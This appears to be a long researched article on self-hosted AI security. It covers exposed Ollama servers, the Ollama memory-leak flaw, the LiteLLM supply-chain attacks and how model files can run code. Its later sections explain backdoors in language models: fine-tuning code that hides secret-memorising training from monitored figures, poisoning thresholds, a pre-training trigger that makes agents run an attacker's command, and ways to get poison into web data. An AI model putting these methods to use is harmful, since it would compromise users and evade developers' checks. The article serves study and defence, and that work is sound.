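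More experienced programmers scored higher, but not by much. A typical step up in experience improved the odds of avoiding a flaw by 43% according to the paper's text, but by 23% according to one of its tables. Experience in security made no significant difference. The average score was 1.81 out of five without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with the paid version, but these differences could be due to chance. In every group, more than 90% of the programs had the same flaw, which would let another website send requests in a logged-in user's name.

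In the study by Mousavi and colleagues, none of the 44 professionals wrote a fully secure program, with or without GitHub's Copilot assistant. Few realised this. After the Gmail task, only seven said their solution was insecure. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) likewise found that years of experience did not predict who would notice security problems in AI-assisted work, though only two of its participants caught problems that the instructions hadn't mentioned.

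This evidence does not show that complete beginners are as safe as professionals. Everyone in the studies by Jost and colleagues and by Mousavi and colleagues had at least a year of programming experience, unlike the accountant. AI may also make a bigger difference to beginners because it helps them finish their programs. In the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot got the program to work, compared with 10 of 22 without it. Programs that don't work rarely reach the public, so an assistant that helps more developers produce working programs will also lead to more insecure ones online, even if it makes no individual program less secure.

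Specialists also make configuration mistakes. *VibeGuard* (2026) attributes a leak from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to the company's packaging settings rather than the program's code. Wiz had earlier found a data leak at the model developer DeepSeek. In 2020, an experienced engineer found that outsiders could reach services he had told Docker to keep local. Docker's changes to the firewall had probably conflicted with his own rules, as Geerling explains in *Be careful, Docker might be exposing ports to the world*.

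Intruder's results suggest that a tool's design matters more than its users' skill. About 31% of the Ollama servers it found were open, compared with 0.2% of the Open WebUI installations. Users of the two tools are unlikely to differ that much in skill, since both attract people who want to run their own models. Part of the gap may arise because Open WebUI is a website that people visit, so a login is an obvious feature, while Ollama mainly handles requests from other programs. But Marr's team read the source code of several AI projects and found that a fresh installation often had no login and gave every visitor administrator access.

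Tool makers are also better placed than beginners to fix the problem. To protect herself, the accountant would have to learn about ports, firewalls, keys and database rules, and the next beginner would have to learn the same things. Ollama could change its Docker instructions once so that new installations accept only local connections, and Wiz suggests that AI assistants could switch on row-level security whenever they create a Supabase database. Safer defaults would not prevent every mistake, because someone would still have to decide which clients may see which files, and users can usually turn off a login they find inconvenient.

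## How is data stolen through the software around a model?

Attackers can steal data through a flaw in the server that runs a model, through a poisoned package that the server or its developers install, or through code that comes with a model download. The best evidence of actual theft in 2026 concerns poisoned packages. Researchers have also shown how an attacker could read an Ollama server's memory or collect secrets during fine-tuning, but they don't report that anyone has done so.

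### A flaw in the inference server

The accountancy firm's Ollama server could leak data even if nobody had connected it to the client files. In May 2026, the security company Cyera disclosed a flaw in Ollama, CVE-2026-7482, that let an outsider copy parts of a server's memory without logging in. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.1 out of 10.

The flaw was in how Ollama made uploaded models smaller by storing each weight less precisely, a process called quantization. An uploaded file includes a figure for how much data it contains, and older versions of Ollama used this figure without checking it. If the figure in a malformed file was far too high, Ollama read past the end of its buffer, the piece of memory set aside for the file, and copied whatever lay beyond into the new model. An attacker could then use Ollama's feature for publishing models to send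 the new model, including the copied memory, to an outside server.

The programming language Ollama is written in normally prevents this kind of mistake. But according to The Hacker News, the developers had used a feature that bypasses the language's memory protections.

The stolen memory could include users' messages, the instructions given to the model, and API keys for other services. Ollama has to hold conversations in memory while it works, so an employee's question about a client's tax return at the accountancy firm might be there when an attacker's file arrived. Cyera warns that the loss would be greater if programmers had connected a coding agent to the server, because the files and command results the agent sends to the model would pass through the same memory.

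Cyera estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers are reachable from the internet, but its advisory doesn't explain the count. The scan by SentinelLABS and Censys had found far fewer hosts, most of which did not stay online for long. Some of the 300,000 servers may also have been running a repaired version, so the number that could leak data was probably lower. The count excludes servers inside company networks, which an intruder already inside the network could have attacked.

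Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1. Neither Cyera nor The Hacker News says when that version was released, so their accounts don't show how long the fix was available before the disclosure. Several more versions probably came out during that time, because The Hacker News also mentions version 0.22.0. Owners who update routinely would have been safe before they heard about the flaw, while those who wait for a security warning may have been exposed until the disclosure.

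Two other flaws, in Ollama's updater for Windows, were still unfixed when The Hacker News reported them. Researchers at the security company Striga had told the developers about them on 27 January 2026 and published after waiting 90 days. The updater did not check that a new version came from Ollama, and a fake update could place a program, such as one that steals browser passwords, where Windows would run it at every login. The attacker would first have to control the server from which the victim's computer fetched updates, so these flaws are much harder to exploit than the memory leak.

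### Flaws in a gateway

Many organisations also run a gateway, a program that passes requests from their software to different AI models. A gateway often holds the keys to every AI service the organisation uses, which makes it a good target for thieves. LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway that can reach more than 100 models.

LiteLLM reported several leaks of its own in 2026. In one, an optional safety filter could cause the gateway to write users' API keys into its logs in plain text, even without an attack. Anyone allowed to read the spending records or monitoring data could have seen the keys.

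A second flaw, CVE-2026-42208, allowed SQL injection in the gateway's code that checks whether a caller's key is valid. It affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. A third flaw could let outsiders reach the gateway's management functions without logging in, but only in installations that met three conditions.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

In March 2026, attackers stole data by publishing two malicious packages under the name of the LiteLLM gateway on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. The theft made LiteLLM widely known, but it did not depend on a flaw in the gateway. The attackers probably gained the ability to publish these versions by first compromising Trivy, an open-source program that checks software for known flaws.

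Trivy was a useful target because a scanner has to read a lot of data to do its job. According to Trend Micro, that data includes configuration files, memory and environment variables (settings that often hold passwords and keys). Thousands of projects run Trivy automatically whenever they build their software.

According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the attack began in late February, when an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a misconfigured build process and stole a powerful access token from the Trivy project. Trivy's developer, Aqua Security, replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, so an intruder who still had access may have been able to read the new ones.

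On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The group also redirected nearly every version label of the tool that runs Trivy on GitHub, so projects set to use an old, trusted version received the attackers' code instead. The code collected secrets from the build systems that ran it.

LiteLLM's build system used the scanner Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company, describe three mistakes that they believe let the attackers get a publishing credential. The build system installed whichever version of Trivy was newest. It ran all its steps in one shared environment, so Trivy had access to secrets meant for other steps. It also kept long-lasting publishing credentials in environment variables. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the step that ran Trivy had access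 to more than 230 secrets, including keys for many AI companies' services.

The exact route from Trivy to LiteLLM is still unproven. Boost Security examined a sample of LiteLLM's build logs from 19 to 24 March, and every build in the sample had installed a clean version of Trivy. The malicious version may have run in a build outside the sample or on a developer's own computer, and Boost Security could not rule out a route that did not involve Trivy. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) nevertheless attributes the theft of the publishing token to Trivy, as Dholakia and Jaff do.

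Accounts also differ on how the malicious versions reached PyPI. SOCRadar writes at one point that LiteLLM's build system published them, but LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers bypassed the build system and uploaded the packages directly. LiteLLM's account is more convincing because Boost Security found no matching releases on GitHub, where LiteLLM's normal process would have left them.

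### What the malicious versions collected

The attackers published version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway, while the code in 1.82.8 ran every time Python started on the computer, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM.

The code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, environment variables, and the keys that administrators use to log in to other machines. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. If the transfer failed, the code could create a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and put the stolen data there, according to SOCRadar. It also installed a program that stayed on the computer and checked for further instructions, so removing LiteLLM did not end the intrusion.

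Some victims had probably never heard of LiteLLM, because several tools for building agents, including CrewAI and OpenHands, install it automatically. If the accountant's coding agent had chosen one of these tools that morning, the firm's email and document keys could have been stolen from the server before she wrote any code.

A mistake in the attackers' code helped expose them. SOCRadar reports that the code started so many processes that computers ran out of memory, and engineers traced the crashes to the package. A researcher posted a public warning on GitHub at 11:48. An hour later, the attackers closed the warning using the account of Krrish Dholakia, LiteLLM's chief executive. They also posted spam under it. Boost Security found that 293 of the warning's 334 comments were generic messages, such as thanks for a helpful answer. These came from 123 accounts, many of which seemed to belong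 to real developers whose login tokens the group had presumably stolen.

### How long were the packages online, and how many people downloaded them?

LiteLLM says the packages were online for about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between the upload and the quarantine, which stopped further downloads. PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI carried out the quarantine and its timeline fits other records. PyPI received the first of 13 reports 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, about ten minutes after the warning appeared on GitHub. Boost Security found that the packages were still available at 12:49, more than two hours after the first upload.

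Download counts also differ, with Particle News reporting more than 40,000 and PyPI over 119,000. The lower count would be plausible for a 40-minute window, so these two early figures, the count and the window, may come from the same underestimate of how long the packages were online.

PyPI used the download count to estimate how many people were exposed to this kind of attack. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 260,000 times while the malicious versions were online. Since 119,000 of those installations fetched a malicious version, PyPI concluded that 40% to 50% of installations took the newest version. The others had presumably requested a specific older one.

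The 119,000 downloads don't represent 119,000 victims. A build system may download the same package many times a day, each time onto a temporary machine with few or no secrets. But a single download onto a machine with access to many other systems could expose hundreds of keys.

LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe because it specified exact package versions. The company's hosted service was also safe. LiteLLM advised other users to return to version 1.82.6 or earlier. Some of those versions, including 1.82.6, turned out to contain the SQL injection flaw described above. Users who stayed on them avoided the malicious code but kept a flaw that attackers could later read about.

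### How many organisations lost data?

Nobody knows how many organisations lost data through LiteLLM. The most quoted figures come from the security company CloudSEK, which obtained about 434,000 captured files and linked them to more than 2,500 organisations. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) says that these totals are not a count of victims.

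The collection is better evidence about Trivy than about LiteLLM. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 of the organisations and found that 2,085 of them (95%) had appeared before 24 March, when the LiteLLM packages were released. The earliest record dates from 19 March, 18 minutes after the malicious Trivy version came out. Only the other 103 organisations could have been first exposed through LiteLLM, and some of those may also have been exposed through Trivy. SOCRadar describes the collection as an incomplete sample, so the true number for LiteLLM could be higher.

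Another analysis of the same collection, *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations* (Kurmi, 2026), counts how many organisations had each kind of secret in the files:

| Secret | Organisations | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Login tokens in a common web format | 999 | Act as a logged-in user of an internal service |
| Private keys | 480 | Log in to servers or sign software |
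| Amazon cloud keys | 320 | Enter the organisation's cloud account |
| GitLab personal tokens | 308 | Read or change source code |
| GitHub personal tokens | 183 | Read or change source code |
| OpenAI keys | 157 | Use paid AI models at the owner's expense |

Kurmi, whose company sells protection for build systems, describes all 78,330 secrets as stolen. SOCRadar is more cautious and rates 56% of the matches between files and organisations as high confidence. Even a high-confidence match shows only whose system a file came from, not whether the secrets still worked or whether anyone used them. One organisation had 3,459 secrets in six files, possibly because its software had printed a long list of settings. Volkswagen appears in the collection with thousands of build records but no secrets.

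The evidence of harm is much stronger in a few cases. SOCRadar reports that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers had entered a European Commission cloud account through the Trivy compromise. They took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data. Boost Security's records show that the attackers also made 70 of LiteLLM's private repositories public in just over three minutes. Some had names suggesting they were customers' live systems, and one contained a private key for creating software licences.

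TeamPCP could also use stolen publishing tokens to attack more packages, so the supply of stolen tokens may matter more than the number of people who installed any one package. PyPI describes a similar compromise of telnyx, a package for telephone services, whose malicious version was online for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

### The second LiteLLM compromise

Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October 2026, although the company had improved its release process after the first attack. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the second attack to 27 May, when someone mistakenly published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool. Staff soon noticed and removed the file. They also marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.

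The tool was an experimental platform for AI agents that proposed changes to LiteLLM's code. The agents needed access to GitHub, and the company had given them a token belonging to the owner of all its repositories. On 10 October, an attacker used the old master key to enter the platform and took the token. The attacker then used it to steal two engineers' tokens and search other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI services.

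LiteLLM normally required approval from a device kept in its office to publish a new version. That week it had relaxed the rule to release fixes faster, so one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used one stolen identity to start the malicious release and another to approve it. Wang acknowledges that someone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

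| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| How the attacker published them | Stolen publishing credential | LiteLLM's own release system |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | About 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Downloads | Over 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official Docker image | Safe | Compromised |

After March, LiteLLM began signing its releases so that users could check where they came from. The October version went through the company's own system, which signed it as usual. A valid signature therefore showed that LiteLLM's system had produced the package, but not that the company's staff had meant to publish it.

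The October thieves were testing stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload, according to findings by Wiz reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). They wanted to know which AI models each account could use, presumably to run them at the owner's expense. These tests are stronger evidence of theft than a download count, although no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote.

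The October attacker remains unidentified. Australian police have charged two men whom they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack.

### Why can a model file run code?

A model download, like a package, can contain malicious code. Many older model files use pickle, a format that can save almost any Python object. Some objects can't be rebuilt from numbers alone, so a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding them, and those instructions can make Python call a function.

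Python cannot reliably distinguish a function call that rebuilds part of a model from one that copies the user's passwords. The malicious code can finish running before the model answers its first question, and the model may then behave normally.

Formats such as safetensors remove this risk by storing only the weights and a description of how to arrange them. But they don't protect against mistakes in the program that loads the file. The malformed file in the Ollama attack was in GGUF, which also stores weights and settings rather than Python instructions. It caused a leak because Ollama relied on false information about the file's size.

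A model download may include code even if its weights file is safe. Many new models have an internal design that standard software doesn't support, so their developers add Python code that describes it. Users have to let this code run to load the model.

*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face needed this permission. It also cites a larger study of five model-sharing sites, which found over 45,000 repositories with code that runs automatically. None of the sites isolated the code from the rest of the user's computer.

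These figures show how many repositories could carry an attack, not how many are malicious. Malicious models are harder to count because custom code is often legitimate, so a scanner has to determine its purpose. A count of flagged files could be too low because scanners miss some malicious files, or too high if they flag harmless code.

### Stealing secrets during private fine-tuning

Li and colleagues showed that an attacker could steal secrets from a computer used to fine-tune a model, even if the computer has no internet connection. Malicious code on the computer could not send the secrets out directly, but it could store them in the model.

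In their scenario, the attacker publishes a model with altered code. A firm downloads it, fine-tunes it on private data and then offers the finished model to the public, for example as a customer-service chatbot. The attacker has no access to the firm's computers and can only send the model ordinary questions.

During fine-tuning, the altered code scans the training data as it passes through the model for text that resembles a password, key or phone number. Finding these secrets is difficult because they are rare. In one of the study's datasets, a collection of business emails, they made up only about 0.37% of the data. A model trained normally would be unlikely to memorise a random string that appeared once in its training data.

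The code therefore gives each secret a label and repeatedly trains the model to produce the secret when someone asks for it by label. It hides this extra training from the main progress figure the firm would monitor. After the chatbot goes online, the attacker uses the labels to ask for the secrets one by one. Each answer includes a check value, which lets the attacker tell a real secret from one the model made up.

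The researchers tested the attack mainly on a small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it to write code, answer medical questions and summarise emails, using 6,500 to 14,436 examples per task. The attack succeeded more than 98% of the time in the default setting, in which they trained a small set of added weights. An attack counted as a success only if the model reproduced the secret exactly and the attacker could verify it. The model did its intended job only slightly worse than before.

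Li and colleagues also report that the attack got past code audits, filters for unsafe content, and a method that looks for unusually unpredictable text. Someone who knew about this attack might still notice that a file that should only describe the model's design contains code that reads training data. But a firm that downloads a model with thousands of lines of unfamiliar code may have no one who can review the code.

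A firm would lose its secrets only if it chose the malicious model, allowed its code to run, left secrets in the training data and let the attacker query the result, so the success rate doesn't mean that 98% of firms would lose theirs. The accountancy firm could easily do the first three. But its assistant is for its own staff, so an attacker would need a way to reach it, such as a server left open without a login.

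Li and colleagues cite a 2024 inspection in which South Korea's privacy regulator found national identity numbers and credit card numbers in the training data of six AI providers. Many firms fine-tune models on internet-connected machines, where malicious model code could send the training files straight to the attacker without having to make the model memorise them.

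## How much poisoned data does it take to plant a hidden behaviour in a model?

In experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple hidden behaviour in models with up to 13 billion parameters, and fewer than 100 examples were sometimes enough during fine-tuning. Getting an agent to reliably produce an attacker's command took about half a million documents. Today's largest models are much bigger than those in most of these experiments, and a real attacker would have to get the documents into the training data.

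### How does training create a backdoor?

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. After each prediction, training adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. If one phrase always comes before the same response, the model learns to give that response whenever the phrase appears.

Suppose someone adds 50 invoices to a public bookkeeping dataset. Each has an inflated total, the label "approved" and the same odd phrase in its notes. A model trained on the dataset can learn that the phrase means approval, because nothing else in those invoices predicts the label as well. The thousands of genuine invoices do little to correct this, since none of them contains the phrase.

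The accountancy firm would not find the backdoor in its own tests unless a tester happened to guess the trigger phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave a poisoned model eight standard tests, and its scores were within one percentage point of the clean model's. After some further training on clean text, even a phrase that resembled the trigger rarely set off the hidden behaviour.

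### How many documents does it take in pre-training?

Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, and larger models would require more. If this were right, the largest models would be the hardest to poison.

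In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half or twice that amount, to see whether the amount of clean text mattered. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text and ran each combination three times.

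The hidden behaviour was to write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured it with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

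The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. For the smallest model, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the training text, a share about 22 times as large, yet the attack worked equally well on both. Larger models see more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but they also need fewer examples to learn something, so the two effects may roughly cancel out.

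Gibberish is easy to plant but not very useful to most attackers. The researchers chose it because they could measure it during pre-training. They also taught a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, and again the number of poisoned examples the model had seen mostly determined the result.

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. A short imitation of safety training worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned the model to answer German questions in English, which taught the opposite of the hidden behaviour, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero. A real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to correct. But ordinary safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, so it may weaken a backdoor that makes a model comply with them. The study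 did not test whether its backdoors would persist through the full training of a commercial model.

### How many examples does it take in fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning uses much less data than pre-training, and attackers can succeed with fewer poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's service, again with German as the hidden behaviour. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

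They also planted a more dangerous behaviour in the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B, which learned to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. They fitted a formula to the results, in which *S* is the attack success rate, *n* is the total number of examples and *p* is the number of poisoned ones:

*S* ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*p*)

Each extra poisoned example makes 0.86^*p* smaller, so the size of the dataset soon stops mattering. By this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that slightly different data could have produced a different formula, so this one only summarises this experiment.

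The amount of poisoned data needed also depends on the developer's settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the model's weights. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, raising the learning rate to 16 times its lowest setting cut the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate from 90 to 20.

Poisoned examples don't need to contain harmful answers. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) paired harmful requests containing a trigger with a one-word answer agreeing to help. About 50 of these examples, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000, were enough to change the models' behaviour. The Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, often agreed to new harmful requests and then answered them, while GPT-3.5 mostly agreed but did not answer. A filter that checked only the answers in the training data would have missed these examples.

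Planting a more complicated behaviour took more examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) did 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, trying to make it add a tool call that would steal the user's credentials. They counted a run as successful if the model added the call in at least 90% of triggered tests. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common from about 1,000.

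The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the dataset, since runs with too few poisoned examples failed even when these made up nearly half the data. But the share affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden, so an attacker who adds too much poisoned data risks exposing it. When the clean examples at least equalled the poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit.

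The studies don't reliably show that stealing credentials is about ten times harder to teach than switching languages, because they used different models, training methods and definitions of success. Chance also plays a large part. In one case, Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models on the same mix of data, changing only the random starting conditions, and the attack success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

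The choice of poisoned examples can matter as much as their number. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) tested three backdoors on Llama 3 8B and found success rates from 3% to 80%, depending only on which examples they used. Some examples are redundant, and some work better together. The researchers used the results of a few hundred fine-tuning runs to train a small model to predict which sets would work. Choosing examples with this model raised the success rate by an average of 30 percentage points over the best existing selection methods.

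Most studies pick poisoned examples at random, so they may overestimate how many a careful attacker needs. But an attacker has to pay for the practice runs, which are most useful to someone who knows the victim's base model and training data. Projects that publish both make these practice runs easier.

Backdoors from fine-tuning can also fade. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples first and followed them with 100,000 clean ones, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. But a small firm may fine-tune on only a few thousand examples and then deploy the model immediately, which leaves little clean training to weaken a backdoor.

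### Can poisoned web text take over an agent?

The most worrying result concerns agents, which can act on what they have learned. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pre-training text, then used clean data to train the models into agents. The hidden behaviour was to issue a command that would download a script from the attacker's server and run it on the user's computer. An attacker could change the script at any time without altering the model again.

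The researchers trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then trained the models to follow instructions and use a command line, then to prefer safer answers, and finally to complete command-line tasks using rewards. This is a small version of how a developer might build a real agent.

The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One was ordinary text that could appear in file names on a particular organisation's computers, so the attacker would not need to do anything once the agent was in use. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page.

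With the ordinary trigger, the largest agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests, and in a single attempt for 50.9%. With the rare trigger, the rates were 10.5% over 32 attempts and 1.8% in a single attempt. The researchers prefer the 32-attempt figure because a widely used agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs it to work only once. The single-attempt figure better reflects the danger to one user making one request.

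Later training didn't remove the backdoor. With the ordinary trigger, the 32-attempt rate for the largest agent was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests. When tested on ordinary command-line requests without the trigger, none of the finished agents produced the attacker's command.

The form of the poisoned text made a large difference. Documents that described the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose led to the 92.7% result, while sample conversations that showed the behaviour reached only 3.2%. This is probably because the prose taught the models a supposed fact they could use in new situations, while the conversations taught them a pattern that later training replaced. Poisoned text in ordinary prose is also harder for developers to spot when they filter their data than a suspicious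 conversation.

### Is 250 documents enough to take over an agent?

No run in the agent study succeeded with 250 documents. But its documents were much shorter than those in the 2025 study, at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained only about 50,000 tokens. The test with 2,500 documents is a fairer comparison because it used about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 study.

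| Study and behaviour | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish, up to 13 billion parameters | 250 | 420,000 | Worked at every size |
| Hu and colleagues, command, ordinary trigger, 4 billion parameters | 250 | about 50,000 | 0% in 32 attempts |
| Hu and colleagues, command, rare trigger, 4 billion parameters | 2,500 | about 500,000 | 1.4% in 32 attempts, 0.07% in one |
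| Hu and colleagues, command, rare trigger, 4 billion parameters | 50,000 | about 10 million | 0.8% in 32 attempts, 0.04% in one |
| Hu and colleagues, command, rare trigger, 4 billion parameters | about 500,000 | about 100 million | 10.5% in 32 attempts, 1.8% in one |
| Hu and colleagues, command, ordinary trigger, 4 billion parameters | about 500,000 | about 100 million | 92.7% in 32 attempts, 50.9% in one |

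With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the training text, the agent produced the command in about 22 of 32,000 attempts. It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor was real but very weak. This result comes from a single training run with the rare trigger. Nobody tested 2,500 documents with the ordinary trigger on the largest model, where that trigger might have worked better. On the two smaller models, that combination had no effect by the end of training.

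Similar amounts of poison therefore gave very different results. The agent had to produce one exact command, whereas any gibberish counted as success in the earlier study. The agent's backdoor also had to survive several more stages of training. The two studies can't show which difference mattered more, but the 250-document result doesn't carry over to every behaviour. The 92.7% result came from roughly 240 times as many poisoned tokens.

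### Would the attack work on the largest models?

The answer depends partly on whether the behaviour the attacker wants requires a certain number of poisoned documents or a certain share of the training data. If the number matters, 250 documents might still be enough to make a model trained on 10 trillion tokens write gibberish. If the share matters and the attacker needs 0.1%, poisoned documents would have to make up 10 billion of those tokens, which is about 50 million documents as short as those in the agent study. A large group of volunteers might be able to insert 250 documents, but inserting 50 million would be hard even for a government.

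For simple behaviours, the evidence suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their share of the training data, at least up to 260 billion tokens. For the agent backdoor, the evidence is unclear. The main experiments all used the same 100 billion tokens of text, so the number and the share always changed together. In a few extra runs, Hu and colleagues gave each model 50,000 poisoned documents and a different amount of clean text. After all stages of training, the 32-attempt rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Neither the number nor the share explains that pattern. The pattern may be mostly chance, because these were single runs and results in the main experiments also varied a great deal between runs.

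The share of poisoned data does matter for an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that corrupted text raised a model's perplexity on clean text roughly in proportion to *ε^a*, where *ε* is the corrupted share and *a* depends on the model and how long it has trained. They prove that *a* is 2 in simple, smooth cases, so cutting the corrupted share to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. The measured values of *a* were not whole numbers, but the damage still shrank with the share. Clean text can dilute this kind of harm because it teaches the general skills that the corrupted text disrupts, but it can't dilute a backdoor in the same way if it never contains the trigger.

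Studies also disagree about whether larger models are easier to poison:

- In the agent study, the 32-attempt rate with the ordinary trigger rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models grew.
- For gibberish, Souly and colleagues found no clear difference between 600 million and 13 billion parameters.
- Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, taught models to favour one company over a rival. After clean fine-tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion.
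- *ToxScreen* (2026) tested several backdoors on models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and found no steady trend. A backdoor that changed the tone of answers worked at 12 billion parameters but not at 7 billion or 70 billion.

The results probably disagree partly because the planted behaviours differed. A preference between two companies has no trigger, so it can affect many ordinary answers and later training has many chances to change it, whereas a response to a rare trigger may never come up in later training. The models in *ToxScreen* also differed in more than size, because they came from different developers who had trained them differently. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, likewise found that the success of fine-tuning attacks depended on the model and did not rise steadily with size.

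Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 230 times as many parameters as the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, and 750 times as many as the largest agent in Hu and colleagues' study. Hu and colleagues expect large models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because the attack kept getting stronger up to 4 billion parameters. They may be right, but three model sizes are not much to base a forecast on. Commercial developers also add training stages that the study left out, such as extra training on high-quality text towards the end of pre-training, and nobody knows how well the backdoor would survive them.

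Some evidence on fine-tuning comes from a larger model. Muhamed and colleagues extended their method to Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, through a fine-tuning service that gave them no access to the weights. An attacker who can influence a fine-tuning dataset therefore doesn't need to run a large model privately to plan an attack on it.

### Can an attacker get text into the training data?

In most poisoning experiments, the researchers put the poison into the data themselves, so they don't test how an attacker would get it there. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to study this. Some image datasets contain only captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures separately. If a website's owner lets its domain name expire, someone else can buy the name and put different pictures at the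 old addresses.

The researchers calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million images. In a private test, replacing 1,000 images made an image model mislabel a chosen image 60% of the time.

Carlini's team found a different weakness in Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on copies of the site that Wikipedia makes twice a month. Wikipedia copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could change an article just before it is copied, and the false text would stay in the copy after a volunteer had corrected the live page. According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini's team estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens in this way.

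Some of these weaknesses are easy to fix. After the researchers warned the maintainers of ten image datasets, six began to publish digital fingerprints that let users check whether a picture has changed. But three large datasets that came out after the first version of the paper did not include fingerprints.

Graf and colleagues studied poisoning through comments posted on other people's web pages, which requires no expired domains or careful timing. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text for pre-training, and found comments on about 3.4% of them. They replaced comments in saved pages with their own text, without posting anything on real sites, then ran the pages through the software that prepared the data for Olmo, a fully open model.

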